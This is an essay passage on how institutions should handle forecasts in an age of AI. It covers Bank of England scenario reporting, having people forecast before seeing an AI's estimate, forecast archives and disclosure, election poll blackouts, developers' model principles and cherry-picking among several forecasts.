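Many economists had doubts about the scenarios. Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, collected responses from people who follow the Bank closely. Charles Goodhart, a former member of its rate-setting committee, thought that choosing among a huge number of possible scenarios was even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. Aikman pointed out that outsiders could check over the years whether inflation fell within the fan chart's bands as often as it should, but that it wasn't clear how anyone could check scenarios this way.

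The Bank adopted the recommendations gradually. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep a central projection that a majority of the committee considered a "reasonable baseline" and, for the time being, fan charts based on past errors. From November 2025 the minutes included each member's own explanation of their vote, a form of recorded dissent.

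In April 2026 a war in the Middle East made energy prices so uncertain that the Bank of England published no central forecast. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month had three scenarios instead. In scenarios A and B, inflation rose to a little over 3.5% at the end of the year and then fell, while in C it passed 6% in early 2027.

Two months later, Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, discussed the weaknesses of this approach in *Central reservations* (2026). He argued that a scenario is always a departure from some central view, so the central forecast exists whether or not the Bank publishes it. If the Bank doesn't, markets and commentators will supply their own. He also repeated Goodhart's warning that people tend to treat the middle of three scenarios as the forecast. A ministry that refused to publish a probability of war would face a similar problem, because journalists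 would ask a chatbot for one.

In its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Bank of England brought back the central projection, alongside two scenarios. It projected that inflation would reach about 5% in mid-2027, roughly midway between the peaks in B and C. Anyone who had taken B as the Bank's forecast in April would have expected inflation to be falling by then. But nobody can fairly call the Bank's April forecast wrong, because the April report didn't attach a probability to each scenario.

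Taylor suggested giving the public some idea of those probabilities, and an AI forecaster could do this easily. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that energy prices fall, a 30% chance that they stay high and a 10% chance that they jump. If it puts the chance of a recession at 10%, 30% and 70% in those cases, its overall estimate is

$$0.6 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 30\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 22\%.$$

The reader gets a forecast that researchers can score and learns that it depends heavily on energy prices. The forecast can also be conditional on the government's own plans.

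Stating a forecast's conditions also helps people evaluate it after it fails. In January 2026 the Bank published its first evaluation of its past forecasts, which was another of Bernanke's ideas. Taylor reports that the Bank put the actual energy prices and other conditions into its old models and found that these explained much of the peak error in 2022. This is some evidence that the models were better than their forecasts made them appear. But forecasters can abuse the method by blaming every failure on a condition they didn't foresee, and a government that chooses the scenarios can leave out the embarrassing ones.

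### Forecasting before seeing the AI's number

People who see an AI's estimate first may never form one of their own. A simple safeguard is to make them write down their forecast before they see the AI's. This preserves what they know and gives them practice at forecasting. It also lets an organisation find out whether they would have done better without the AI.

Showing people other evidence before an AI's answer may weaken the AI's influence without hiding the answer. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on product reviews, an AI summary changed people's opinions more when they read it before customers' reviews than when they read it after them. The customers' reviews had about the same influence in either order.

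*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists who made one assessment on their own and then another with an AI's recommendation. In the second, they gave slightly more weight to their first judgement than to the AI's recommendation. Time pressure strengthened the AI's influence, which is worrying because officials have the least time in a crisis, when a shared mistake would do the most harm.

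Forming an opinion first can also make people too attached to it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) had people predict prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Those who received no explanation of the AI's prediction stayed closer to their first answers than those who received one. A common type of explanation tended to move people's answers towards the AI's instead. Another, designed to show what information the AI could add, didn't increase their attachment to either prediction.

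*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) measures this drawback more clearly. Participants answered first, and could switch if an AI disagreed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Those whom the experiment had made more concerned about their image followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often than the comparison group and were less accurate, at 78.2%. When they overruled the AI, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Because everyone answered first, the study doesn't show that the order caused the loss of accuracy. But it suggests that officials will find it hard to abandon a forecast they have announced to their colleagues.

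None of these experiments involved forecasts of public events, so the size of the effect there is a guess. The procedure would probably work best if first forecasts were anonymous and a fixed formula combined them with the AI's, so that nobody had to back down in public. An office could set the formula's weights using a few hundred resolved questions and change them if the AI improved.

The procedure also takes time. An analyst who spent half an hour on each of 1,000 questions a year would need 500 hours, more than a quarter of a working year, to produce forecasts that a machine makes in minutes. An office could limit the rule to questions that inform large decisions, plus a random sample of the rest to keep its staff in practice.

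### Archives and disclosure

A public archive of forecasts lets outsiders check a forecasting company's whole record, not just the successes it advertises. Each entry needs the exact question, the date and the model version, and the company must not be able to delete it. If publishing a forecast could change the outcome, the company can deposit it sealed and open it later.

An archive that covers several systems can also expose a slant that scores don't reveal. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that a company raises its estimates by 20 points on ten questions about one country's elections, and that rival systems normally differ from the group's average by about 10 points on such a question. Over ten unrelated questions, those differences would average out to about 3 points, but questions about one country are related, so perhaps 7 points is more realistic. A 20-point gap would still justify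 asking the company for an explanation, without waiting for the election.

Auditors can't tell from this comparison whether a system that differs from the others is biased or has detected something they missed. The comparison also can't reveal a bias that all the systems share. The archive has to contain the answers that ordinary users receive, which auditors can collect by entering the questions into the public product.

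Disclosure would help readers more immediately. French law requires anyone who first publishes an election poll to say who carried it out, who paid for it, when it took place and how many people answered. An AI forecast could carry a similar note on whether the system saw a market price, what it assumed the government would do and whether the company trades on its own forecasts. The note wouldn't fit on a television ticker, but it could go on a linked page. Most viewers would ignore it, so it would mainly serve the few journalists and rivals who check.

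### Blackouts before a vote

Many countries ban publishing polls just before or during an election. India's rules are among the broadest. Section 126A of its main election law bans exit polls from the start of voting until half an hour after it ends, a period that can last several weeks when a national election is held in stages. The penalty is up to two years in prison, a fine or both. In March 2017, after some outlets carried other kinds of predictions during state elections, the Election Commission said that predictions by astrologers, tarot readers and political analysts during this period also broke the spirit of the law. It has repeated the warning at later elections.

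An AI forecast published by an Indian newspaper would seem to fall under the same warning, which applies to predictions by anyone. The warning's legal force is less clear, because the law defines an exit poll as a survey of how people have voted, and a model that only uses old polls and news isn't a survey. It is also doubtful whether a chatbot "publishes" anything when it answers one voter in private. No national blackout law appears to mention AI probability forecasts by name.

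The evidence supports a short blackout better than a long one. Exit polls clearly reduced turnout in the French overseas territories, but there is no comparable evidence for forecasts published weeks before a vote. Long bans also restrict useful speech. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a three-day ban on new polls in 1998, partly because voters have a right to information they may consider relevant.

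Pre-election blackouts on polls and forecasts can be evaded. Italy bans the publication of polls for the last 15 days of a campaign, and Italian websites have got round the ban by reporting the parties' support as the results of imaginary horse races. Chatbots make evasion easier, since anyone can ask a foreign system or run a free model at home. Parties and investors can still pay for private forecasts, so a ban mostly keeps ordinary voters uninformed. A narrower rule could stop large chatbot companies from giving odds while polling stations are open. It would restrict very little speech and cover the hours when a forecast based on early results could do the most harm.

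### What developers ask of their models

AI companies can change what millions of people see without waiting for a law. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. The constitution says that a system talking to so many people could influence society far more than an individual pushing the same views. Claude should therefore offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking and generally keep its political opinions to itself. But it should also be calibrated and not give vague answers just to avoid controversy. The constitution accepts people relying on sources they can't check, such as doctors, provided that their trust depends on how reliable the source is.

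OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda. It also tells them to present contested subjects fairly, and to express uncertainty in words or numbers when a user asks.

These are sensible principles, but they don't settle what a chatbot should do when someone asks who will win an election. A forecast of 80% isn't a political opinion, and refusing to give it could look like the vagueness that Anthropic warns against. Yet a company that gives the same 80% to everyone who asks has the kind of mass influence that also worries Anthropic. The documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model's actual behaviour can differ.

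Before the 2024 elections, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many election questions and sent users to its search engine. By October 2026 chatbots were far more likely to answer, and all ten in Wheeler's test made predictions. But ChatGPT declined to tell the West Virginia voter in NPR's report how to vote. Developers seem to treat predicting a result as more acceptable than recommending a candidate, which is a reasonable distinction.

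A chatbot could help keep its users thinking by giving the range of several published forecasts along with its own, naming the main reason it might be wrong, or asking for the user's estimate first. Users may not welcome being asked first, since the chatbot that withheld its answers in Ming's pilot got low ratings. A company that adds such friction risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so this safeguard probably won't spread unless several large companies adopt it together.

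### Picking the number one likes

When there are five forecasts, people can pick the most convenient one. For example, a minister who wants to cut the epidemic budget will quote the lowest estimate, and a charity raising money for vaccines will quote the highest.

Credit ratings show the danger of letting an interested party choose which forecast to publish. Bond issuers could ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the most favorable. In 2009 Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in a theoretical model that published ratings would then be too generous even if every agency was honest. In their model, the problem was worse for complicated securities, on which the agencies' opinions differed most.

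The same reasoning gives a rough measure of the harm. If five honest forecasts typically differ from their average by 5 percentage points, the highest will usually be about 6 points above it, so a minister gains little by picking it. If they typically differ by 15 points, the highest will be about 17 points above the average, which could easily change a decision. But that much disagreement also means that nobody knows the answer very well, which a government with a single forecaster wouldn't have found out.

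An institution can prevent most picking of convenient forecasts by choosing its method before it sees the numbers. For example, it can name five forecasters, announce that it will use their median, and publish all five estimates. Even if two of the five are corrupt and exaggerate as much as they can, the median will be no higher than the highest of the three honest estimates. Someone other than the minister should choose the panel. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar reform, under which a board would have assigned rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law replaced it with a study.

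No such rule can bind voters, who will keep choosing the forecasts they like. They can do the same with a single authority by rejecting it, as Alexander did with the treaty forecasts. If a panel's median is public, someone who quotes an outlier at least has to explain why the other four are wrong.
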